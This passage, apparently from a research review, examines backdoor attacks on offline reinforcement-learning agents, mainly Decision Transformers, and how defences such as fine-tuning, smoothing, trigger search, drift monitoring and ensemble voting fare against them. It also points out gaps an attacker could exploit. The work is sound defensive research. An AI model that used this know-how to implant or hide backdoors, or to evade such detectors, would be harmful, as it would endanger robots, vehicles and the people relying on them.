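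This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. It comes from a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional map that places similar activations close together. The plot compares a clean model with a backdoored one, both running on clean trajectories, and their activations overlap almost perfectly. Any well-made backdoor should give this result, because the two models are supposed to behave alike on clean inputs. To support the explanation, the plot would have to compare clean and triggered inputs within the backdoored model.

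The account suggests an easy test, though this is an inference and not a reported experiment. The defender could cluster only the activations at state tokens, which are the natural place to look because the model predicts each action there. The algorithm in the example would then only have to separate values near 10 from values near 11, which it could do if clean states vary by much less than 1. If clustering still failed, the difference between token types would not be the main problem.

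Other results suggest that the trigger leaves a trace that defences can use. Spectral detection found this trace on HalfCheetah, and activation-based pruning weakened the backdoor by removing the neurons that responded most to the trigger. The trigger must also change the activations from which the model computes its action, because otherwise the action would stay the same.

Activation clustering was weak even on agents without such tokens. Gong and colleagues tested it and spectral detection against BAFFLE, their attack on offline datasets. Their average F1 scores on the four tasks were 0.12, 0.07, 0.21 and 0.34. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a perfect detector scores 1.) If a tenth of the inspected steps are poisoned, as in BAFFLE's datasets, flagging every step gives a precision of 0.1, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.18. On that assumption, the two methods did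 worse than flagging every step on two of the four tasks. The mixture of token types in a Decision Transformer may make detection harder, but it can't have caused these failures.

Gong and colleagues also tried Neural Cleanse, which attempts to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a small input change that produces the backdoor's behaviour. It did not recover their triggers either.

### Fine-tuning on clean episodes

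Fine-tuning continues the model's ordinary training on data the defender trusts. The defender needs the weights, modest computing power and some clean trajectories. Dai and colleagues used ten clean trajectories, the same number the attacker uses to implant the backdoor.

After 10,000 steps on HalfCheetah, a tenth of the original training, the attack success rate fell to 0.040, while benign performance was still 0.917. No other defence in the study came close to this combination. However, the triggered output remained near the target action, which Dai and colleagues describe as a residual effect of the attack.

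The success rate counts only outputs within a set tolerance of the attacker's target, so it can fall to zero while the backdoor still has a large effect. Suppose the target is 1.0 on all six joints, the tolerance is 0.1, and fine-tuning changes the triggered output from 1.0 to 0.85. The success rate drops from 1 to 0, but the robot still applies 85% of its maximum torque at every joint. The attacker has lost precise control but may still be able to make the robot fail.

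The reported results give only the success rate and the return without a trigger. Measuring the return with triggers would show how much danger is left after fine-tuning. In an earlier experiment, ten triggers in a row reduced a backdoored model's return almost to zero. Repeating it on the fine-tuned model would show whether near misses do similar harm.

Fine-tuning on clean data probably weakens a backdoor as a side effect, by shifting weights that the backdoor shares with normal behaviour. The clean trajectories contain no triggers, so the training loss never directly penalises the triggered output. This would explain why the backdoor fades only partly, and it makes the outcome hard to predict for another task or target.

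The source of the clean data may therefore matter too. A user could easily collect episodes by running the suspect model itself, since it behaves normally without a trigger. But the model already predicts its own actions almost perfectly, so the loss would be close to zero, the weights would hardly change, and the backdoor might survive. Episodes from a different agent would probably work better. Both points are untested inferences.

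A defender would also find it hard to know when to stop training, because measuring the attack's success rate requires the trigger, and benign performance hardly changes as the backdoor fades. Without the trigger, about the best a defender can do is train for a fixed, generous number of steps, which risks overfitting to a handful of episodes.

An attacker might also implant a backdoor that survives fine-tuning. *BadVLA* (Zhou et al., 2025) describes such an attack on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot actions. It reports success rates near 100% and a backdoor that is robust to fine-tuning. These models do not condition on a return, so the result does not transfer directly, but it is a reason not to assume that fine-tuning will generally remove backdoors from large robot policies.

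### Why BAFFLE survived fine-tuning

Fine-tuning did far less against BAFFLE. Gong and colleagues found that it changed the triggered performance of value-based, policy-based and actor-critic agents by an average of only +3.4%, +8.1%, −0.9% and +1.2% on the four tasks. These results and the near-zero success rate on the Decision Transformer do not show that backdoors are easier to remove from sequence models, because the two experiments differ in too many other ways.

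TrojanTO modifies a finished model with a brief period of extra training. The clean weights are probably still close to the modified ones, so a little clean data may be enough to move the model back towards them. Agents attacked with BAFFLE learn the backdoor and the task together from the start, so they have no earlier clean state to return to. A sequence model trained on BAFFLE's data might retain its backdoor as strongly as those agents do.

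TrojanTO also has to produce one exact action, while BAFFLE only has to produce actions that are bad enough. A small change to the outputs is therefore enough to make TrojanTO miss its target, but it barely affects BAFFLE.

The studies also used different measures. Gong and colleagues measured how much return the agent recovered under the trigger, while Dai and colleagues counted hits on the target action. In the earlier example, where the model's triggered output moves from 1.0 to 0.85 on every joint, fine-tuning has removed the backdoor if we count target-action hits. But it may have achieved almost nothing in terms of return, because the robot falls over in both cases. If this were happening, we would expect to see the residual effect that Dai and colleagues mention.

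A fair comparison would require training a Decision Transformer, a behaviour-cloning agent and a TD3+BC agent on the same poisoned dataset, fine-tuning each on the same clean data for the same number of steps, and then measuring each agent's return when the trigger is present.

### Smoothing and gradient clipping on driving agents

None of these five defences is applied to the training data. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested one that is, and another that changes the training algorithm, in simulated driving. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who introduced the Decision Transformer.) The trigger was the movement of other cars, such as two cars passing the victim on both sides at once. The attacker poisons 10% of an offline dataset so that the victim's car suddenly turns left or brakes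 when the trigger occurs.

The first defence, trajectory smoothing, averages each recorded action with its neighbours before training to reduce the sudden jumps the attacker inserted into the data. Chen, Feng and colleagues used a window of three steps.

The second, DP-SGD, limits how strongly any training example can affect the network. It scales down large gradients and adds random noise:

g ← g × min(1, C / ‖g‖) + noise

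Here g is the gradient and C is the largest length allowed. If C is 4, a gradient of length 8 shrinks by half and one of length 3 is unchanged. Clipping helps if poisoned examples produce unusually large gradients.

The table shows the average reward when the trigger appears, and the share of trips that failed after smoothing. Every trip failed without a defence and with DP-SGD.

| Task and target action | No defence | DP-SGD | Smoothing | Failed trips, smoothing |
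|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, left turn | 7.0 | 14.9 | 66.9 | 100% |
| Easy, braking | 35.0 | 36.2 | 318.9 | 21% |
| Medium, left turn | 50.7 | 53.8 | 73.1 | 100% |
| Medium, braking | 55.5 | 60.2 | 198.4 | 24% |
| Hard, left turn | 42.6 | 49.1 | 58.2 | 100% |
| Hard, braking | 66.1 | 67.3 | 206.4 | 31% |

Smoothing removed most of the harm from the braking backdoor. On the easy task, it restored the reward to 82% of the 388.1 that a clean agent earns. On the two harder tasks, agents with smoothing failed 24% and 31% of their trips, not far above the clean agents' failure rate of about a fifth. Smoothing prevented no failures from the left-turn backdoor.

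Chen, Feng and colleagues think a turn combines steering and speed in too intricate a way for smoothing to handle. A simpler possible explanation is that a weakened turn may still take the car off the road, while a weakened brake leaves it moving forward.

They attribute the failure of DP-SGD to the lack of abnormal gradients in the poisoned data. A further difficulty is that, when a tenth of the dataset is poisoned, thousands of examples link the same trigger to the same action. Clipping limits the influence of each example, but their influence still adds up, while the added noise tends to cancel out.

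These results probably do not come from a sequence model. The undefended rewards match those in another test in the study, which points to COptiDICE, an offline algorithm that maximises reward. But smoothing changes the dataset before any model sees it, so one can work out what it would do to poisoned data for a Decision Transformer. With equal weights, a single step of full torque surrounded by zeros

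0, 0, 1, 0, 0

becomes

0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0.

The original BAFFLE edits scattered steps, so smoothing would dilute most of its bad actions. It would weaken a longer run of target actions only at the ends. Smoothing would also blur legitimate actions, and a running robot may have to change its torques sharply from one step to the next. The driving results cover only triggered episodes, so they do not show how the defence affects performance in ordinary use. Neither defence would help against TrojanTO if the developer applied it during the original training, because the attacker changes the model afterwards.

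### A sequence model among the driving agents

The same study attacked one sequence model, the Constrained Decision Transformer (a safety-oriented version of the Decision Transformer), but did not test a defence on it. The model was somewhat resistant even without one. When the trigger appeared, its share of failed trips rose from 15% to 73% on the easy task, from 32% to 69% on the medium one and from 34% to 65% on the hard one, whereas COptiDICE failed every trip under the main attack.

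Even so, a poisoned dataset caused a Decision Transformer variant to fail on roughly two-thirds of trips. At least when the attacker wants a crude, harmful action rather than an exact one, this conflicts with the claim by Dai and colleagues that existing attacks are largely ineffective on such models.

Filtering the data for safety did not stop the attack either. A behaviour-cloning agent trained only on trajectories with a low safety cost failed 92%, 73% and 71% of its trips when the trigger was present. The poisoned trajectories also have a low safety cost, so they pass the filter.

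Chen, Feng and colleagues suspect that the Constrained Decision Transformer resists the attack because its policy is partly random and sometimes picks an action other than the target. Another possible explanation is that the poisoned trajectories, as they describe them, are much shorter than normal ones and have lower total rewards. A model that conditions on return would learn to associate the target action with low returns, so it would be less likely to choose that action when a user requests a high return. Return conditioning would then be a partial defence, which an attacker could undo by raising the false rewards.

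The two explanations lead to different predictions. If randomness in choosing actions protects the model, the attack should get stronger when the model always takes its most likely action, whatever return the user requests. If the requested return protects it, the attack should get stronger as the user requests lower returns.

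## Backdoor defences built for other agents

Fine-tuning on clean episodes weakened TrojanTO, but those episodes never contained the trigger. Researchers who defend other kinds of agent have tried to find the trigger, to detect strange actions while the agent runs, or to train the agent so that a few poisoned episodes cannot corrupt it. Nobody appears to have tried these methods on a return-conditioned model, so what this section says about how they would work on one is inference.

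### Training an opponent to find the trigger

*PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) defends simulated robots that compete in two-player games such as sumo wrestling. It studies BackdooRL, an attack triggered by a sequence of movements by the opponent. The victim learned the backdoor by imitating a mixture of winning and quickly failing episodes, much as a sequence model would, except that it was not given a requested return.

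The defender freezes the suspect agent and trains an opponent against it, rewarding the opponent with the negative of the suspect's reward. The opponent acts for 10 steps against a humanoid robot, or 40 against a four-legged one. A backdoored agent takes a while to fail, so the opponent then stands still for 50 steps while the defender adds up the suspect's rewards. If the humanoid falls, or the four-legged robot's total reward is an extreme outlier, the opponent has probably found a trigger.

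Guo and colleagues repeated the search from many random starting conditions on 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each game and type of agent, and classified every agent correctly. But a single search can easily miss a trigger. In the hardest case, a four-legged robot, only 11.6% of searches had found one after 2,000 training iterations. If searches are independent, a defender would need 38 of them to find such a trigger with 99% probability.

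To remove the backdoor, the defender takes the episodes in which the agent failed, replaces its bad actions with better ones, and retrains the agent to imitate these corrected episodes along with normal ones. This raised the win rate by at least 3% over ordinary fine-tuning. An earlier version of the paper, *PolicyCleanse* (2022), acknowledges that the method is sensitive to attackers who adapt to it, but argues that adapting would make the backdoor weaker and easier to notice.

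The search needs an environment that returns rewards, but it doesn't need access to the suspect agent's weights. It could test a Decision Transformer if the defender fixed the target return at a high value, since a low return doesn't suggest a backdoor when the user asked for a low return. The need for an environment is the bigger obstacle, because people often choose offline learning when they have no simulator.

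TrojanTO's trigger would also be harder to find this way, because one forced action may reduce the reward very little. The defender could hold each candidate trigger for ten steps in a row, which did far more harm in Dai and colleagues' tests.

The removal step suits a sequence model. The corrected episodes pair the trigger with a good action, so the imitation loss would directly penalise the attacker's action. But the defender would have to recompute the returns-to-go. Otherwise the good actions would keep the low returns of the failed episodes, and the model might not choose them when a user requests a high return.

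### Finding the trigger by planning

Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, search for the trigger directly instead of training an opponent. They use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible action sequences and extends the most promising ones. Here a sequence is promising if the suspect agent does badly. For an opponent's action a in state s, the estimated value is

Q(s, a) = −r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

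where r is the suspect's reward and a′ is the opponent's next action. Because of the maximum, one disastrous continuation is enough to draw the search further in that direction. The opponent's movements are continuous, so the search sometimes tries a random one and sometimes one close to the most harmful found so far.

The table gives the share of random starting conditions from which each method found a trigger within 1,000 episodes. The last three rows come from a simulated mobile network and differ in how readily the backdoored controller responds to its trigger.

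| Agent | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.030 | 0.609 | 0.997 |
| Four-legged robot | 0.586 | 0.595 | 0.946 |
| Network, responds readily | 0.013 | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| Network, responds sometimes | 0.020 | 0.484 | 0.906 |
| Network, responds rarely | 0.015 | 0.121 | 0.735 |

PolicyCleanse did hardly better than random search on the four-legged robot. It had fewer episodes than the 3,000 in its original humanoid test, where it found about 80% of triggers. Plan2Cleanse found no triggers in clean agents, but a tree search cannot cover every sequence and may miss a rare one.

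At deployment, Plan2Cleanse checks whether the opponent's action is close to a known trigger. If so, it simulates 500 short continuations, starting from slightly altered versions of the agent's action, and executes the action with the best predicted return. The humanoid's win rate under attack rose from 34.7% to 53.3%. A clean agent won 47.0%, so some of the gain probably comes from planning ahead and would help a clean agent too. On the four-legged robot, PolicyCleanse did better, with a win rate of 40.3% against 31.3% for Plan2Cleanse. Each replanned action on either robot requires about 2,000 simulated steps, which may be too slow for real-time control.

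A defender can query a Decision Transformer as Plan2Cleanse requires. However, the method restarts simulations from the current state alone, which is not enough for a sequence model because its next action depends on its whole context window. The simulator would also have to save and restore the last 20 states, actions and returns-to-go.

Replanning might also stop working after the first step, because the triggered state is still in the window and the planner uses the suspect model to simulate what happens next. Those simulations could contain the backdoor's behaviour. The defender would probably have to replace the triggered state in the window too, for example with an estimate from the steps before it.

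Sensor triggers like TrojanTO's also have a large search space. On Walker2d, there are 680 ways to choose three of the 17 sensor readings. If each of the three values must fall within a particular twentieth of its range, random search succeeds about once in 5.4 million attempts (680 × 20³). Planning would shorten this search only if a nearly correct trigger already did some harm.

On Atari games, Chen, Chin and colleagues use a simpler method. They divide each frame into 49 squares, paint over one at a time, and look for a square that changes the agent's action when covered. Together with replanning, this raised the score under attack on Pong from 0.03 to 0.95, where 1 is the maximum in their setup. The method needs frames that already contain the trigger. On an Atari Decision Transformer, the defender would have to paint over the same square in every frame in the window, because the trigger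 might still be visible in an older one.

### Reconstructing the trigger from the model

*BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) removes backdoors from a finished policy without knowledge of the attack or the policy's training. It reconstructs a likely trigger and then fine-tunes the policy. *SHINE* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024) also reconstructs the trigger and retrains the policy to resist it. According to the comparison by Chen, Chin and colleagues, both methods require access to the weights, and BIRD also requires clean data.

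The evidence on SHINE conflicts. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that SHINE raised the score of a backdoored Breakout agent under attack from 33.1 to 570.9, and that BIRD raised it to 404.0. The agent scored 445.3 without the trigger. But Chen, Chin and colleagues could not reproduce SHINE's published performance, even with the official code and advice from its first author. The two groups' results for state projection also differ, with the defence keeping 94% of the clean Breakout score in one study and 48% in the other. These gaps suggest that results depend heavily on the setup, and a new implementation for sequence models could go wrong just as easily.

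A user who downloads a Decision Transformer has its weights, so they can compute gradients through it and, in principle, reconstruct a trigger. Both methods then fine-tune the policy, and a sequence model would have to be trained to imitate good actions on triggered inputs. This fine-tuning would be useless if the reconstruction were bad, as Neural Cleanse's was for BAFFLE.

### Watching the distribution of actions

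BehaviorGuard looks at the probabilities that an agent assigns to its actions, and uses neither rewards nor a reconstructed trigger. The defender first records clean runs and computes the mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ of each action's probability pₖ. At every later step, the program computes a drift score:

D = ½ Σ ((pₖ − μₖ) / σₖ)²

If an action normally has a probability of 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.05, a rise to 0.15 adds 0.5 to the score and a rise to 0.90 adds 128. Once the score has exceeded the 95th percentile of the clean scores for five steps in a row, the program has a 50% chance at each step of replacing the agent's action with the most common action at that point in the clean runs.

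The table shows how much performance each defence recovered under attack, where 1 means a return to the clean level:

| Attack | BIRD | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacks | 0.883 | 1.074 | 1.054 |
| False rewards within the normal range | 0.641 | 0.722 | 1.090 |
| Trigger spread over four frames | 0.737 | 0.875 | 0.981 |
| Trigger spread over a team's actions | 0.817 | 0.840 | 0.953 |

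BehaviorGuard's advantage is largest where the rewards look normal, as one would expect, since it does not use them. It took 35 minutes in total on the Atari tasks, compared with 1.3 hours for BIRD and 6.8 hours for SHINE.

However, the formula can miss triggers in agents whose action probabilities normally swing between 0 and 1. If an agent gives "up" a probability of 1 in half of its steps and 0 in the other half, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so "up" adds 0.5 to the score at every step, whether or not a trigger caused it. The method should therefore work best on agents that usually spread their probability over several actions. Yu and colleagues have not yet tested it against an attacker who deliberately keeps the drift small.

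An Atari Decision Transformer outputs the action probabilities that BehaviorGuard needs. The defender would have to record the clean runs at the target return the user later requests, because a different target can change the actions even without a backdoor.

A Decision Transformer trained with squared error outputs a single action and no probabilities, so the score cannot be computed. Yu and colleagues describe their competitive robot games as having continuous actions, but their formula assumes a fixed list of actions, and they leave continuous-action policies to future work. It is unclear how they obtained the probabilities in those games.

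A defender could instead compare each joint's torque with its mean and standard deviation in clean runs. This might catch a backdoor that applies full torque to every joint, but it would probably miss one that applies zero torque, which may be closer to the mean than most normal actions are.

Because of the five-step rule, BehaviorGuard would not respond to a single triggered step, which is all TrojanTO needs to force its target action. In the persistent version of the attack, the robot would take several bad actions before BehaviorGuard intervened. The replacement actions might not help either. The right torque at step 300 depends on where the robot's legs are, so the usual action for that step could make the robot fall.

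### Voting among many policies

*COPA* describes a method for training on data that may be poisoned. The developer divides the episodes into, say, 50 groups and trains a separate policy on each. At deployment the policies vote, and the agent takes the action with the most votes. Each episode's group depends only on its own contents, so changing one episode never moves another, and adding or removing one can affect only one policy.

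This gives a guarantee that the developer can calculate. Suppose that 31 policies vote to brake, 15 to turn left and 4 to turn right. The worst an attacker can do with each corrupted policy is to move a vote from braking to turning left, which shrinks the lead by two:

| Corrupted policies | Brake | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 15 | 4 |
| 7 | 24 | 22 | 4 |
| 8 | 23 | 23 | 4 |

The agent still brakes after any seven changes. Eight can produce a tie, which a fixed rule breaks. Replacing an episode counts as two changes, because the old and new versions may belong to different groups. The agent therefore still brakes after up to seven added episodes or three replaced ones.

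*COPA* tested its defence with 50 policies, trained with deep Q-learning or one of two variants, on the Atari games Freeway and Breakout and a simulated highway driving task. The defence tolerated the most poisoning on Freeway. Adding up the votes over several recent steps helped on Freeway, because good actions there change little from one step to the next, but it usually did not help on the other two tasks. *COPA* also computes a lower bound on the return of a whole episode by following every action that the poisoned vote could select and taking the lowest return. This bound assumes an environment without randomness.

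The guarantee is too small to cover the attacks described earlier. Even if all 50 policies agree, 25 corrupted policies are enough for a tie. If an attacker poisons 10% of a 600-episode dataset, the 60 poisoned episodes will reach about 35 of the 50 policies. If those policies all learn the backdoor, the target action wins the vote whenever the trigger appears. BAFFLE's scattered edits would probably alter almost every long episode. Voting is a better defence against an attacker who can contribute only a handful of episodes.

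Sequence models could replace the Q-learning policies in *COPA*'s vote. The vote needs discrete actions, which a Decision Transformer for Atari produces. For continuous actions, the developer could take the median torque for each joint. A minority of corrupted policies cannot move that median outside the range of the other policies' outputs. However, *COPA*'s guarantee does not cover this version, and taking the median separately for each joint could combine torques that do not work together.

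The requested return creates two problems. First, if the user requests the highest return in the whole dataset, a single poisoned episode can change the request that all 50 models receive, and the guarantee fails. The user would have to choose the target from knowledge of the task instead. Second, some groups may have no high-return episodes. If 100 of 1,000 episodes reach the requested return and the developer assigns episodes to groups at random, six or seven of the 50 groups will probably contain none of those 100.

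Training 50 transformers takes 50 times as much compute as training one, if each gets the same number of updates. Giving each model a fiftieth of the updates would keep the total compute about the same, but the models might then learn too little. In either case, the agent has to store 50 models and run all of them for every action. That is practical for the three-layer models used in the D4RL experiments, but probably not for a large pretrained model.

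Voting offers no guarantee against an attacker who edits the final weights. Its guarantee is based on the number of training episodes changed, and TrojanTO changes none. An attacker who can edit all 50 models can give them the same backdoor, so they will all vote for the target action when the trigger appears. Keeping the models in separate places might help if the attacker could reach only a few. A user who downloads only one finished model can't use voting.

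### Could training methods for corrupt data remove a backdoor?

The Robust Decision Transformer's weighting and label correction would probably be unreliable against a backdoor. Both target labels that the model predicts badly, but the model can learn to predict the poisoned labels well.

Suppose the normal torque on a joint is 0.2 and the attacker's label is 1 whenever the trigger is present. The initial error is about 0.8, so with β = 1 the Gaussian weighting keeps 53% of the label's weight. Training still moves the output towards 1, which shrinks the error and raises the weight, so the backdoor becomes easier to learn.

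The result may differ when the target is far from normal on many joints. If the method sums the squared errors over six such joints, the starting weight is only 2%, and the model might never learn the backdoor. A target of 0.3 on each joint would keep 94% of its weight. The weighting might therefore block the extreme targets that are otherwise easiest to implant, but have little effect on targets close to normal behaviour. Training the Robust Decision Transformer on poisoned data with both kinds of target would test this.

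Label correction could even reinforce the backdoor, because it starts halfway through training, when the model has probably already learned the trigger. Suppose 100 records contain the trigger, of which 90 have the poisoned label, 1, and 10 still have the correct label, 0.2. A model that learns the average predicts 0.92. Its error is 0.08 on the poisoned labels and 0.72 on the correct ones, so label correction is more likely to overwrite the correct ones.

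Starting earlier would flag too many correct labels. A defender might do better to look for groups of labels whose errors fall unusually fast, because one fixed action tied to a clear trigger should be easier to learn than walking. Some normal actions are also easy to learn, so the defender would have to inspect flagged records before deleting them.
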